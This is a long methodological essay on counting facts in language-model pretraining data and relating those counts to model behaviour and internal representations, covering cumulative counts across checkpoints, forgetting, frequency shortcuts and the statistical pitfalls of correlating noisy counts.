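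Pythia would be a good way to test whether copies matter, since it includes standard and deduplicated models of the same size. A researcher could count the same facts in both versions of the Pile, then correlate each model's causality scores with both counts. If copies matter, the raw count should better predict the standard model's scores, and the deduplicated count should better predict the deduplicated model's. If the deduplicated count better predicts both models' scores, distinct statements probably matter more than copies.

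## When the content was seen during training

A count over the whole corpus includes text that an intermediate checkpoint hasn't processed yet. The earliest OLMo 7B checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues studied had processed 41 billion of about 2 trillion tokens, so a whole-corpus count is about 49 times too high for that checkpoint.

If the developers shuffled the data well, every common item has about the same error, so the correlation at that one checkpoint hardly changes. The error matters more when a researcher compares checkpoints. Suppose the pairs in one relation occur together 49,000 times on average in the whole corpus, and those in another 1,000 times. The more common relation reaches 1,000 at the first checkpoint, and the rarer one at the end of training. If only exposure matters, the results for the two relations should be similar at those two points. Cumulative counts, which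 stop at the checkpoint, give both relations the same value, while whole-corpus counts put them 1.7 units apart on a base-10 log axis.

### Batch Search

Merullo and colleagues wrote a program called Batch Search to get cumulative counts. It reads the token sequences that the model trained on, in this way:

1. Rebuild the training batches in their original order. OLMo's developers publish tools for this. Each batch is a table of token numbers with one training sequence per row.
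2. Convert every search term into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
3. Scan all the rows for all the terms at once, and record the position of every match.
4. Count a co-occurrence whenever two terms appear in the same row.
5. Add up the matches from the first step to step $t$.

If a term has matches at steps 2,100, 9,800, 9,800 and 31,000, its cumulative count is 3 at step 10,000 (the 41-billion-token checkpoint of OLMo 7B) and 4 at step 50,000.

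Scanning about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors, or roughly 26,000 tokens per second for each processor. Once the scan is finished, a count for another checkpoint only requires a new sum. Adding a forgotten alias requires another scan, so it helps to complete the list of names first.

Training runs on the same corpus can use different batch orders. Ai2 ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining three times with different random seeds. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these runs, which used the same data in a different order. A phrase has the same count in both runs at the end, but its counts can differ halfway through. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt the order of one run and repeatedly checked samples of it so they could replace particular sequences with their own documents.

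Researchers can also check a rebuilt order against the model. They can measure how much the loss falls between two neighboring checkpoints, both on sequences that the order places in that interval and on similar sequences that it places later. If the order is right, the loss should fall more on the first group. The difference will be small, so the check needs many sequences.

### When the order of the batches isn't public

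Without the order, a researcher can still study the final checkpoint with counts for the whole corpus, as Merullo and colleagues did for GPT-J.

For an earlier checkpoint of a model that trained on shuffled data, she can multiply the whole-corpus count by the share of the data processed so far. This works well for common content but not for rare content. The table shows estimates for a checkpoint at 41 billion of 2 trillion tokens, if the matches are scattered at random:

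| Count in the whole corpus | Estimated count at the checkpoint | Typical error from chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 205 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,500 | 0.7% |

An item with 100 occurrences has a 13 percent chance of not having appeared at all. The errors are larger for content that comes in bursts.

If the developers trained on different sources at different times, this estimate can be badly wrong. A researcher who knows the schedule can count each stage separately and apply the shares within it, including any later stage that the public index leaves out. If she doesn't know it, leaving out the intermediate checkpoints is better than guessing.

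If the developers released a checkpoint with the state of the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights), a researcher can also resume training from there and insert invented facts at known steps. This shows exactly when the inserted facts appeared in training, but not when other content did.

### Frequency as an early shortcut

Chan and colleagues used cumulative counts to find when frequency affects a model's answers. They prompted models to compare two entities, as in "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". France is mentioned about three times as often as Brazil in OLMo 2's corpus, but Brazil is 15 times as large. A model that favors the more frequently mentioned country will therefore incorrectly choose France.

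The study has nine comparisons, covering countries, U.S. states, universities, films and well-known people. Each has a version that asks for the larger value and one that asks for the smaller, which makes 18 variants. Chan and colleagues adapted Batch Search to count every entity, under all its names, up to each checkpoint. They then predicted the model's choice with a logistic regression:

$$P(e_1) = \sigma\left(w_0 + w_f \log \frac{C_t(e_1)}{C_t(e_2)} + w_v \log \frac{v(e_1)}{v(e_2)}\right)$$

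Here $P(e_1)$ is the probability that the model chooses the first entity, $C_t$ is the cumulative count at step $t$, and $v$ is the true value, such as the area. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Every pair appears in both orders, so the constant $w_0$ measures whether the model tends to choose the first or the second name regardless of what the names are.

Chan and colleagues measure the importance of frequency, position and true value by removing each from the regression and seeing how much worse the predictions get. The feature whose removal worsens the predictions most is the dominant one at that checkpoint. A dominant feature can still have a small effect. In one case, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

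At the first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was dominant in 15 of the 18 variants, including eight of the nine where the correct answer has the smaller value. Those eight are good evidence that the model favored frequent names. Larger countries tend to have more mentions (the correlation between the logs of area and count is 0.62), so a model that calls France larger than Luxembourg could be using either area or frequency. But knowledge of areas can't explain why a model picks the country with more mentions when the question is which one is smaller.

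Later in training, the order of the two options usually became the main influence on the models' answers. At 84 billion tokens, when asked who was born more recently, the 32B model chose the person named second in 72.5 percent of pairs. In some tasks, the true values later became the main influence. For the area of countries, this happened at about 400 billion tokens in the 32B model and 1 trillion in the 13B. The 1B and 7B models never learned to compare areas. By the end of this training stage, the 32B model chose the larger country in both orders for 78.1 percent of pairs.

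The frequency phase starts before the first public checkpoint. Chan and colleagues retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch for 1,000 steps and tested it every 200 steps. Frequency was dominant in seven of nine tasks at all five tests. For the area of U.S. states, removing frequency lowered the regression's accuracy by 21.3 points at step 200 and by 8.3 points at step 1,000. Someone who starts with the public checkpoints can therefore miss the period when frequency matters most.

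In shuffled data, the ratio of two common names' counts stays nearly constant during training. France has about three times as many mentions as Brazil at both 9 billion and 5 trillion tokens. Although the relative counts hardly change, their relation to the model's answers does. A correlation can be weak at the final checkpoint even if it was strong earlier, so researchers should report which checkpoint it comes from. In smaller models that Chan and colleagues trained themselves, frequency still had some effect late in training, with higher accuracy when the right answer was the more frequent name.

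### Small models with equal and unequal counts

For these experiments, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on text from OLMo-mix-1124, making two passes over about 1 billion tokens. Such small models don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so the researchers added sentences that state the right answer. The frequency phase peaked at step 200 and was over by about step 1,000, however many of these sentences they added. What followed depended on the amount:

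| Comparison sentences in the data | After the frequency phase |
| --- | --- |
| None or 0.01% | Position stays dominant until the end |
| 0.1% | Position, then true values from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | True values within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

They then changed how often each country appears. In ordinary text, the counts follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. The most common country in their Zipfian data had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest. They also made a nearly uniform version by selecting which sequences to include, and its ratio was 11.

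The models went through a strong frequency phase when trained on Zipfian text. The phase was much weaker with uniform text, and it almost vanished when the comparison sentences were uniform too. This is partly by construction, because if all countries have about the same count, the log ratio is always close to zero and can't predict much. The models trained on uniform data also learned the true values earliest, which is a more informative result. Unequal counts therefore seem to slow learning, at least for this task.

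Selecting sequences changes the topics in the training data as well as the counts. Chan and colleagues point out that making countries equally common can mean removing articles about American politics and adding articles about fruit in Madagascar. For birth years, the distribution in the comparison sentences had a clearer effect, possibly because people are mentioned less often than countries in ordinary text, so the added sentences make up a larger share of their mentions.

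### Does it matter when the count was reached?

Merullo and colleagues find that the timing of exposure makes little difference to linear representations. In OLMo 7B, relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences had causality scores above 0.9, whether they reached that threshold early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B.

This result is about how quickly exposures accumulate. An average of 1,000 co-occurrences means one every 41 million tokens at 41 billion tokens of training, and one every 2 billion at 2 trillion. If the spacing mattered much, these relations should have quite different scores. But in shuffled data, nearly every common relation has appeared recently at every checkpoint. The study doesn't show what happens when exposure stops, because it has no group of facts that were common in the first half of training and absent from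 the second.

Merullo and colleagues also say that they can't draw causal conclusions, because that would require retraining models on different data. A later checkpoint differs from an early one in many ways besides how often the content has appeared in its training data.

### How quickly new facts fade

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) controlled the timing by inserting new facts. The researchers wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed training OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. A third of the passages appeared ten times in the same words, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different words, and the rest appeared once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without them.

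The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some were rewordings, and some required combining several statements. After each exposure to the passage, the probability rose within a few training steps and then gradually fell. Repeated exposures raised it further, because some of the earlier gain remained at the next exposure.

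If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak, then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The constant $a$ is the share lost each time the number of steps grows tenfold. These are its values for OLMo 7B from 500 billion tokens:

| Test sentence | Same words each time | Different words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taken from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
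| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combines several statements | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Exact repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model lost them faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the gains from both were similar.

Chang and colleagues extended these lines to find where the gain would reach zero. For passages repeated in the same words, that point is at about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. They suggest that gains from a fact cannot accumulate if its exposures are further apart than this, however long training lasts. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, a gap of 105 billion allows about 19 exposures.

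I wouldn't rely on this number.

The last measurements came about 1,600 steps after the final exposure, so the lines extend about 16 times further than the data. The estimates for OLMo 7B also range from 72 billion to over 1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the test. Merullo and colleagues' data contain a possible counterexample. A star and its constellation occur together only once every 95 billion tokens on average, but OLMo 7B names the right constellation 84 percent of the time after five solved examples. This isn't conclusive, because a few stars may be more common than the average and some star names indicate the constellation.

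The speed of forgetting also depends on the training settings. Forgetting was slower at 1.5 trillion tokens only because the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights, was lower by then. The difference disappeared when all three checkpoints used the same learning rate. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimated zero point came dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens.

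### Traces of training order

Timing can also affect a model's hidden states. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six groups of them, one after another. When they averaged the hidden states for each group, the six averages lay in training order along one direction. A linear classifier could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for aliases not used to fit it.

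Training the model on an earlier group again moved that group's average to the "most recent" end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average toward that end. Recency and amount of exposure therefore both affect position along the same direction, so a researcher who finds a direction that correlates with frequency should check whether it partly reflects recency.

After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the classifier was still about 60 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when the researchers mixed the groups from the start, its accuracy was only 50 percent. That control is the closest to ordinary pretraining, where most common content appears throughout. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch, so it's an open question whether pretraining leaves a similar trace for content with unusual timing.

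### Do the findings conflict?

For most content, Chang and colleagues' results are compatible with a high causality score at any checkpoint where the relation has accumulated enough exposures. A relation that appears every 2 billion tokens, for example, reappears before the gains from earlier exposures vanish, even under their shortest estimate of how long those gains last.

If the zero point of 105 billion tokens is taken literally and each exposure fades separately, only about 52 of 1,000 evenly spaced exposures in a run of 2 trillion tokens would still have any effect at the end. At 41 billion tokens, all 1,000 would. The same count should therefore have a much larger effect at the early checkpoint, but Merullo and colleagues report no such difference. However, their comparison has only 24 relations, and a relation far above the threshold would pass it under either account, so the comparison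 is stronger evidence against a very large effect of timing than against a moderate one.

The studies also measure different things. Chang and colleagues measure the probability of a phrase, while a causality score measures whether an edit to a hidden state changes the answer, and either effect can fade without the other. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, a model could no longer answer questions about some facts it had learned from repeated statements, but those facts still kept about 69 percent of their original gain in log-probability. Many of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Later training had interfered with the model's use of the older facts without fully erasing them.

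Banaei and colleagues' experiment suggests why a document's timing can hardly matter in the final model even when forgetting is substantial. They inserted documents at known points in the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining and compared the result with Ai2's own run, which otherwise used the same data. Documents from the first 4,000 of 23,852 steps kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. Yet in the final checkpoint, the effect depended only weakly on when a document had appeared. Early documents came when the learning rate was higher, but their effects had more time to fade, and these two influences work in opposite directions.

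For papers inserted up to 32 times, the gain in log-probability per token was almost exactly proportional to the number of exposures. A plain count therefore predicted the gain well in the final model, despite forgetting during training. The evidence comes from whole documents and small numbers of exposures, so it may not apply to linear representations.

### Discounting old exposures

A researcher who wants to test for recency can give older exposures less weight. If exposure $i$ came at time $t_i$, the recency-weighted count at time $t$ is

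$$C_\tau(x,t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}$$

Time can be measured in training steps or tokens. The constant $\tau$ is the age at which an exposure counts 37 percent as much as a new one. A very large $\tau$ gives the ordinary cumulative count.

Suppose two facts each have 100 exposures in a run of 2 trillion tokens. Fact A's are spread evenly over the first trillion and Fact B's over the second. These are their counts at the end:

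| $\tau$ in billions of tokens | Fact A | Fact B | Difference in base-10 log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 47.7 | 78.7 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 86.1 | 95.2 | 0.04 |
| No discount | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Fact A counts for almost nothing when $\tau$ is 100 billion, but the facts count almost equally when $\tau$ is 10 trillion. The choice of $\tau$ can therefore matter more than any matching error in the count.

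Few facts in shuffled data differ this much in timing. If a fact appears 100 times at random points in training, its average exposure time typically varies by only 58 billion tokens, or 3 percent of the run. For evenly spread content, the discount multiplies every count by the same factor, so the correlation at that checkpoint doesn't change. The discount can matter for rare facts, for data that developers introduced in stages, and for comparisons between checkpoints.

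The exponential form is convenient but doesn't match the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured. Here is their line for exact repetition, compared with an exponential that agrees with it after 100 steps:

| Steps since the last exposure | Share left on their line | Share left on the exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The exponential weight shrinks far too quickly for old exposures. A researcher can instead use a weight that falls with the logarithm of age, or add two exponentials, one with a short $\tau$ and the other with a long $\tau$.

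A single $\tau$ may not suit all content either. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*

In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo 2 7B on chemistry text and measured what it forgot. It forgot less of the material that was already easy for the base model to predict. If frequent content tends to be easier to predict, models should also forget it more slowly, and using one value of $\tau$ for all content would discount frequent content too much.

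The formula also doesn't account for the learning rate. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a discount for age alone would wrongly predict that late documents had a much larger effect on the final model. Multiplying each exposure by the learning rate at that step might correct this, but it may not work for factual knowledge. In the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained, the share of newly learned facts was highest in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest.

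For these reasons, it makes sense to use the ordinary cumulative count for the main result and the weighted count as a check. The researcher can try several values of $\tau$ on half of the relations and test the best one on the other half. If the weighted count predicts no better there than the ordinary count, she has no reason to use the discount.

With the positions from Batch Search, she can also pair facts from the same relation that have the same small count, say ten, but very different average exposure times, and compare how often the LRE edit works for the early and late facts. If ten exposures fall at random points in a run of 2 trillion tokens, their average time has a standard deviation of about 180 billion tokens, so a large set of rare facts should contain enough of each. If the edit works equally often for both groups, that would support Merullo and colleagues' claim far more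 directly than their comparison of checkpoints does.

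## How the choice of count changes a reported correlation

Merullo and colleagues correlated causality scores with three different counts, each a reasonable measure of how frequent a relation is. The Pearson correlation is 0.82 for training sequences that contain both the subject and the object, 0.66 for mentions of the subject, and 0.59 for mentions of the object.

The paper later repeats the 0.82 figure under OLMo 7B's name, so it belongs to that model. The other two figures are ambiguous because the sentence that gives them ends "for both OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, respectively", which could mean that both figures apply to both models or that each applies to one.

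Rohweder and colleagues made a similar comparison for Olmo 3 7B, using 28 relations from the same dataset. They counted documents in the model's three published training mixes, matching the two literal names, without aliases, at any distance from each other. They correlated these counts with faithfulness instead of causality, using the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks.

| Count | Correlation with faithfulness |
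| --- | --- |
| Documents with the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents with the object | 0.57 |
| Documents with both | 0.46 |
| Share of the subject's documents that also name the object | 0.45 |
| Share of the object's documents that also name the subject | −0.41 |

Here the object count correlates more strongly with the outcome than the pair count does, the opposite of what Merullo and colleagues found. It's impossible to say why, because the studies differ in model, corpus, relations, window, outcome and statistic. Even within the table, the order is uncertain. With 28 relations, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.78 for the object count and 0.10 to 0.71 for the pair count. Rohweder and colleagues tried ten measures and call the associations exploratory. If the usual 5 percent significance level is divided by ten to account for this, only the object count and a pooled version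 of the fourth row remain significant.

The last two rows depend on the others more than they appear to. Rohweder and colleagues point out that, for any pair that occurs, the first share divided by the second equals the object's count divided by the subject's. Much of the difference between 0.45 and −0.41 may therefore come from how common the objects are.

### What averaging does

Merullo and colleagues compare whole relations, and averages can correlate very differently from the facts behind them. In this invented example, each relation has three facts, and the score could be any measure of how well a fact fits the linear map:

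| Relation | Log counts of its facts | Scores of its facts | Average log count | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 |

The correlation is 1 across the three averages, 0.47 across the nine facts, and −0.5 within every relation. A researcher who sees only the averages might report that frequent facts fit better, even though the least frequent fact in each relation fits best.

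The effect is milder in real data. Rohweder and colleagues predicted faithfulness from a readout of what the network encodes about a subject. Across relations, the correlation was 0.74. When they compared individual facts within a relation, using ranks in place of faithfulness, the median correlation was 0.24, with a range of −0.40 to 0.66. They attribute part of this to the dataset. For the actor Barry Sobel, for example, the readout gave words that fit a rabbi called Henry Sobel.

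The 0.82 correlation is evidence that a relation such as "capital of" tends to have a good linear map when its facts are frequent on average. It doesn't show that, within that relation, France fits the map better than Palau. Rohweder and colleagues tested an LRE for capitals on 22 countries whose capitals the full model gave correctly. The LRE gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset and 5 of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. With so few countries, chance could explain the gap.

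The averaging method also affects the correlation. Rohweder and colleagues' correlation is 0.46 if they average the pair counts and 0.42 if they average the logarithms of those counts. The difference is larger for the share of a subject's documents that also name the object. Suppose one subject appears in 10 documents, 9 of which name its object, and another appears in 990 documents, 90 of which name its object. Averaging the two shares gives about 50 percent, while pooling the documents gives 99 out of 1,000, or about 10 percent. In their data, averaging the shares gives a correlation of 0.45 and pooling gives 0.55. For the share of an object's documents that also name the subject, the correlation is −0.41 with averaging and −0.15 with pooling.

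### Thresholds have units

A threshold depends on the count even more than a correlation does. In the table beside Merullo and colleagues' main figure, mean causality exceeds 0.9 above an average co-occurrence of 1,097 for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo 7B and 4,447 for OLMo 1B. The paper's abstract reverses the first two, giving about 1,000 for OLMo 7B and 2,000 for GPT-J. An earlier version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives only a range of 1,000 to 2,000 for both models.

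The four-digit figures are less precise than they look. They equal $e^{7.0}$, $e^{7.6}$ and $e^{8.4}$, rounded to whole numbers, so the researchers probably read them off a natural-log axis in steps of a tenth or more. A step of a tenth changes the figure by about 10 percent.

A bigger problem is what is being counted. The matches are training sequences for OLMo and whole documents for GPT-J, so the two models' thresholds aren't in the same units. If only 40 percent of the matches state the fact, as Elsahar and colleagues found for capitals in Wikipedia sentences, 1,000 matches contain 400 statements of it. The search also misses statements that use aliases, which makes the count too low. And since the threshold applies to an average across facts, a relation can reach it with one fact that has 10,000 matches and nine that have almost none.

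Finding 1,000 sentences in another corpus therefore does not show that a relation is past the threshold. The threshold would have to be estimated again with the new count.

### How noise in a count lowers a correlation

Suppose a researcher could know the true exposure to every item. Let $x$ be its base-10 logarithm, $y$ the outcome, and $r$ the correlation between them. The count she actually has gives $x + u$, where $u$ is the error. If the error has nothing to do with the true count or the outcome, it adds nothing to the covariance with $y$:

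$$\mathrm{Cov}(x+u,\,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

But it does add to the variance of the count:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x+u) = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2$$

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the numerator stays the same while the denominator grows:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2}}$$

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the count, the share of its variance that is real rather than measurement error. The result goes back to *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (Spearman, 1904), which treated the effect of such "accidental" errors on correlations between psychological measurements.

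These are the observed correlations if the true one is 0.8:

| Typical error in the log count | Equivalent factor | True log counts have a spread of 0.5 | Spread of 1.0 | Spread of 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The effect of count error on a correlation depends on the size of the error relative to the spread of the items' frequencies, both measured as standard deviations. An error of a factor of three in either direction lowers the correlation only slightly when the items range from obscure to famous, but substantially when they have similar frequencies, such as the capitals of mid-sized countries. This is one reason a correlation can be high across relations and low within them.

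The outcome is also measured with error. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) give the general formula, in which the observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the count has a reliability of 0.8 and the causality score 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.68. A score from a relation with 24 test cases can't be very reliable, because its standard error is about 10 percentage points when half the edits succeed.

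Reversing the formula gives the higher, corrected correlation, but this requires an estimate of reliability. A researcher can get one by correlating two counts whose errors are independent and about equally large. Merullo and colleagues' correlation of 0.99 between document counts and sequence counts can't serve as this estimate, because both counts used the same search strings and so miss the same aliases and include the same false matches. It measures only the noise from the choice of window.

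The assumption that errors are unrelated to the outcome is doubtful as well. Names that the matcher miscounts may also be names that the model gets wrong, as with the two Sobels. With a spread of 1.0, an error of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.8, the formula predicts an observed correlation of 0.72. If overcounts go with low scores, so that the error and the outcome correlate at −0.3, the observed correlation is 0.58. If they correlate at +0.3, it is 0.85, which is higher than the true value. Noise is therefore only guaranteed to weaken a correlation when it is independent.

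### Zeros, ranks and bins

The choice between dropping zeros and adding a constant to every count can matter more than anything in the corpus. Suppose five facts have counts of 0, 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 and scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Treatment of the zero | Pearson, log counts | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the fact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add 1 to every count | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Add 0.01 to every count | 0.69 | 0.82 |

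Adding a small constant to the counts before taking logs makes a count of zero an extreme outlier. With a constant of 0.01, counts of 0 and 3 are farther apart on the log axis than counts of 3 and 300. Spearman's correlation is the same for any constant, because the constant doesn't change the order of the counts. If counts are reported per million tokens, the constant has to be added before dividing by the number of tokens, because adding one to a rate is very different from adding one to a count.

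None of these treatments explains why the fact with a count of zero has a better score than the fact with three matches. The most likely explanation is that the pretraining data contains the fact under another name, so searching again with more aliases would be better than picking a constant. Dropping zeros also removes the rarest content, where a frequency effect might be easiest to see.

Spearman's correlation suits causality scores because they can't exceed 1. Once most of the common relations score near 1, a relation with a million co-occurrences can't score much higher than one with 10,000, so a straight line fits badly even if more frequent relations never score lower. But Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it ignores how far apart the counts are. Two neighbors in the ranking are one rank apart whether their counts are 1,000 and 1,010 or 1,000 and 100,000, and a small counting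 error can swap the first pair.

Researchers also use transformations other than the logarithm. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) measures how similarly different models arrange the same data. Under every measure of alignment but one, alignment falls almost linearly as the inverse square root of mean word frequency rises. On that scale, frequencies of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the first gap is ten times the second. On a log scale, the two gaps are equal. The right scale depends on how quickly extra exposure stops mattering, and a plot of the residuals will show which scale fits if the range of frequencies is wide enough.

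Frequency buckets like those of Christoph and colleagues are a good way to show the shape of a relationship, but correlating the bucket averages can greatly inflate the correlation. Suppose log count and score have a correlation of 0.3 across 1,000 facts. If a researcher sorts the facts by count, divides them into ten bins of 100 and correlates the ten pairs of averages, she gets about 0.95, because averaging 100 facts removes nearly all the scatter. Frequency still explains only 9 percent of the variance in score between individual facts.

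### Counts that correlate with each other

Subject counts and pair counts rise together, since a subject with more mentions has more chances to appear near its object. Partial correlations can separate them, as they did for entity and surface frequency in RedirectQA, but the result depends on how strongly the two counts correlate. This is what Merullo and colleagues' 0.82 for pairs and 0.66 for subjects would imply, if both figures are for OLMo 7B:

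| Correlation between the two log counts | Subject count, controlling for pairs | Pair count, controlling for subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | −0.31 | 0.69 |

The pair count remains a strong predictor in every row. The subject count's contribution could be positive, zero or even negative, and the two published correlations aren't enough to determine which.

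Noise in the counts makes it harder to tell which count matters. Suppose only the pair count affects the outcome, with a true correlation of 0.8, and the subject count correlates with the outcome only because it has a correlation of 0.8 with the pair count. With perfect counts, the partial correlation between the subject count and the outcome, controlling for the pair count, is zero. If the pair count has a reliability of 0.8 and the subject count has no error, that partial correlation rises to 0.26. Names are easier to count than facts, so a study could easily find such an effect and mistake it for a real one.

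Regressions with several counts have the same problem. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) examines when a multilingual model first translates a word correctly, based on the model's answers, not its internals. Counts of the source word, of its translation and of the two appearing together explain 8.7 percent of the variance. The source word accounts for 45.1 percent of that, the pair for 37.3 percent and the translation for 17.6 percent. Because the three counts are correlated, these shares can change a lot with a different matcher or a window other than the 150 characters used.

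The low figure of 8.7 percent is weak evidence against frequency, because the predictor for each word pair is its cumulative count up to the step at which the model first got it right. If every word needed exactly 1,000 occurrences, common words would reach that count early and rare words late, so frequency would completely determine the timing. But every word would have the same count at the moment of success, so the regression would find no relationship. Counting all words up to the same fixed step would avoid this.

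*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) runs a separate regression at every checkpoint. The predictor is the log of the number of 512-token chunks that contain both a word in a scene description and the matching word in speech. The outcome is how much the description helps the model predict the spoken word. In transformers, co-occurrence explained the early gains better than the later ones.

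### How many independent units there are

Merullo and colleagues' data has 24 relations and eight OLMo checkpoints. If a researcher treats these as 192 independent points, a correlation of 0.82 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.86. But a relation's counts and scores are similar at neighboring checkpoints, so eight checkpoints of "capital of" provide much less independent evidence than eight different relations. With one point per relation, the interval is 0.62 to 0.92.

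*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 across 80 verbs, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.86. The researchers computed the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 80 verbs at random from their list 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlation each time. For LREs, the bootstrap should draw relations, keeping all of each relation's facts and checkpoints together. Drawing individual facts would treat several hundred facts about people's mothers as separate evidence about how the causality score varies between relations.

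Whether 0.82 is reliably better than 0.66 also depends on the units of analysis, which here are 24 relations. Both correlations use the same relations, so the standard way to compare them is Williams's test, not two separate confidence intervals. The test gives $p \approx 0.06$ if the two log counts have a correlation of 0.8, and $p \approx 0.15$ if they have a correlation of 0.6.

With so few units, one or two bad points can change the result. Two of Rohweder and colleagues' relations have years as answers, and both at first had a faithfulness of 1.000. The tokenizer had made the space before the year a separate token. The LRE and the model both predicted the space, and the scoring compared only that token. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79. With the faulty scores, the correlation between faithfulness and their readout would have been 0.42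 instead of 0.74, and a better count could not have fixed the error.

### Number lines

The other study that relates pretraining counts to a geometric property across several corpora is about numbers. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, presented at the conference ICML in 2026, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four pretraining corpora. They summarized each corpus with a power law:

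$$\mathrm{count}(N) \propto N^{\alpha}$$

The more negative $\alpha$ is, the faster the counts fall as numbers get larger. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found an exponent of −0.77 in this notation for six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents. At that exponent, 10 is 35 times as common as 1,000, compared with 100 times at an exponent of −1.

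Awad and colleagues then took nine base models trained on these corpora and extracted their hidden states for prompts with numbers. They projected these states onto a line with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the states vary most. A scaling factor $\beta$ describes the spacing along the line and is smaller when large numbers are squeezed together more. Models trained on corpora with flatter counts had a larger $\beta$. Models with a larger $\beta$ were also better at comparing numbers, so $\beta$ seems to measure something the models use, or something correlated with it.

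The nine models provide only four values of $\alpha$, one for each corpus. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.67 with nine independent points, but 0.95 with four. Even a perfect match with the predicted order of the four corpora would happen by chance once in 24 times. Models trained on different corpora usually also have different developers, sizes and tokenizers. The tokenizer is a particular worry because Cacioli found that 25 of his 26 test numbers were single tokens in Llama 3, while Mistral split all 26 into several. Awad and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

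A power law also leaves out much of the detail in the counts. It isn't defined at zero, so fitting one requires excluding zero or shifting the scale. If the fit gives every integer equal weight, about 90 percent of the weight falls on numbers of at least 1,000. Years are far more common than other numbers of their size, which can distort the fit. The counts depend on the matching rule too. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), an early study of the Pile, counted integers by splitting the text at white space. Taken literally, that rule treats "24." at the end of a sentence as different from "24", and "1,000" as different from "1000".

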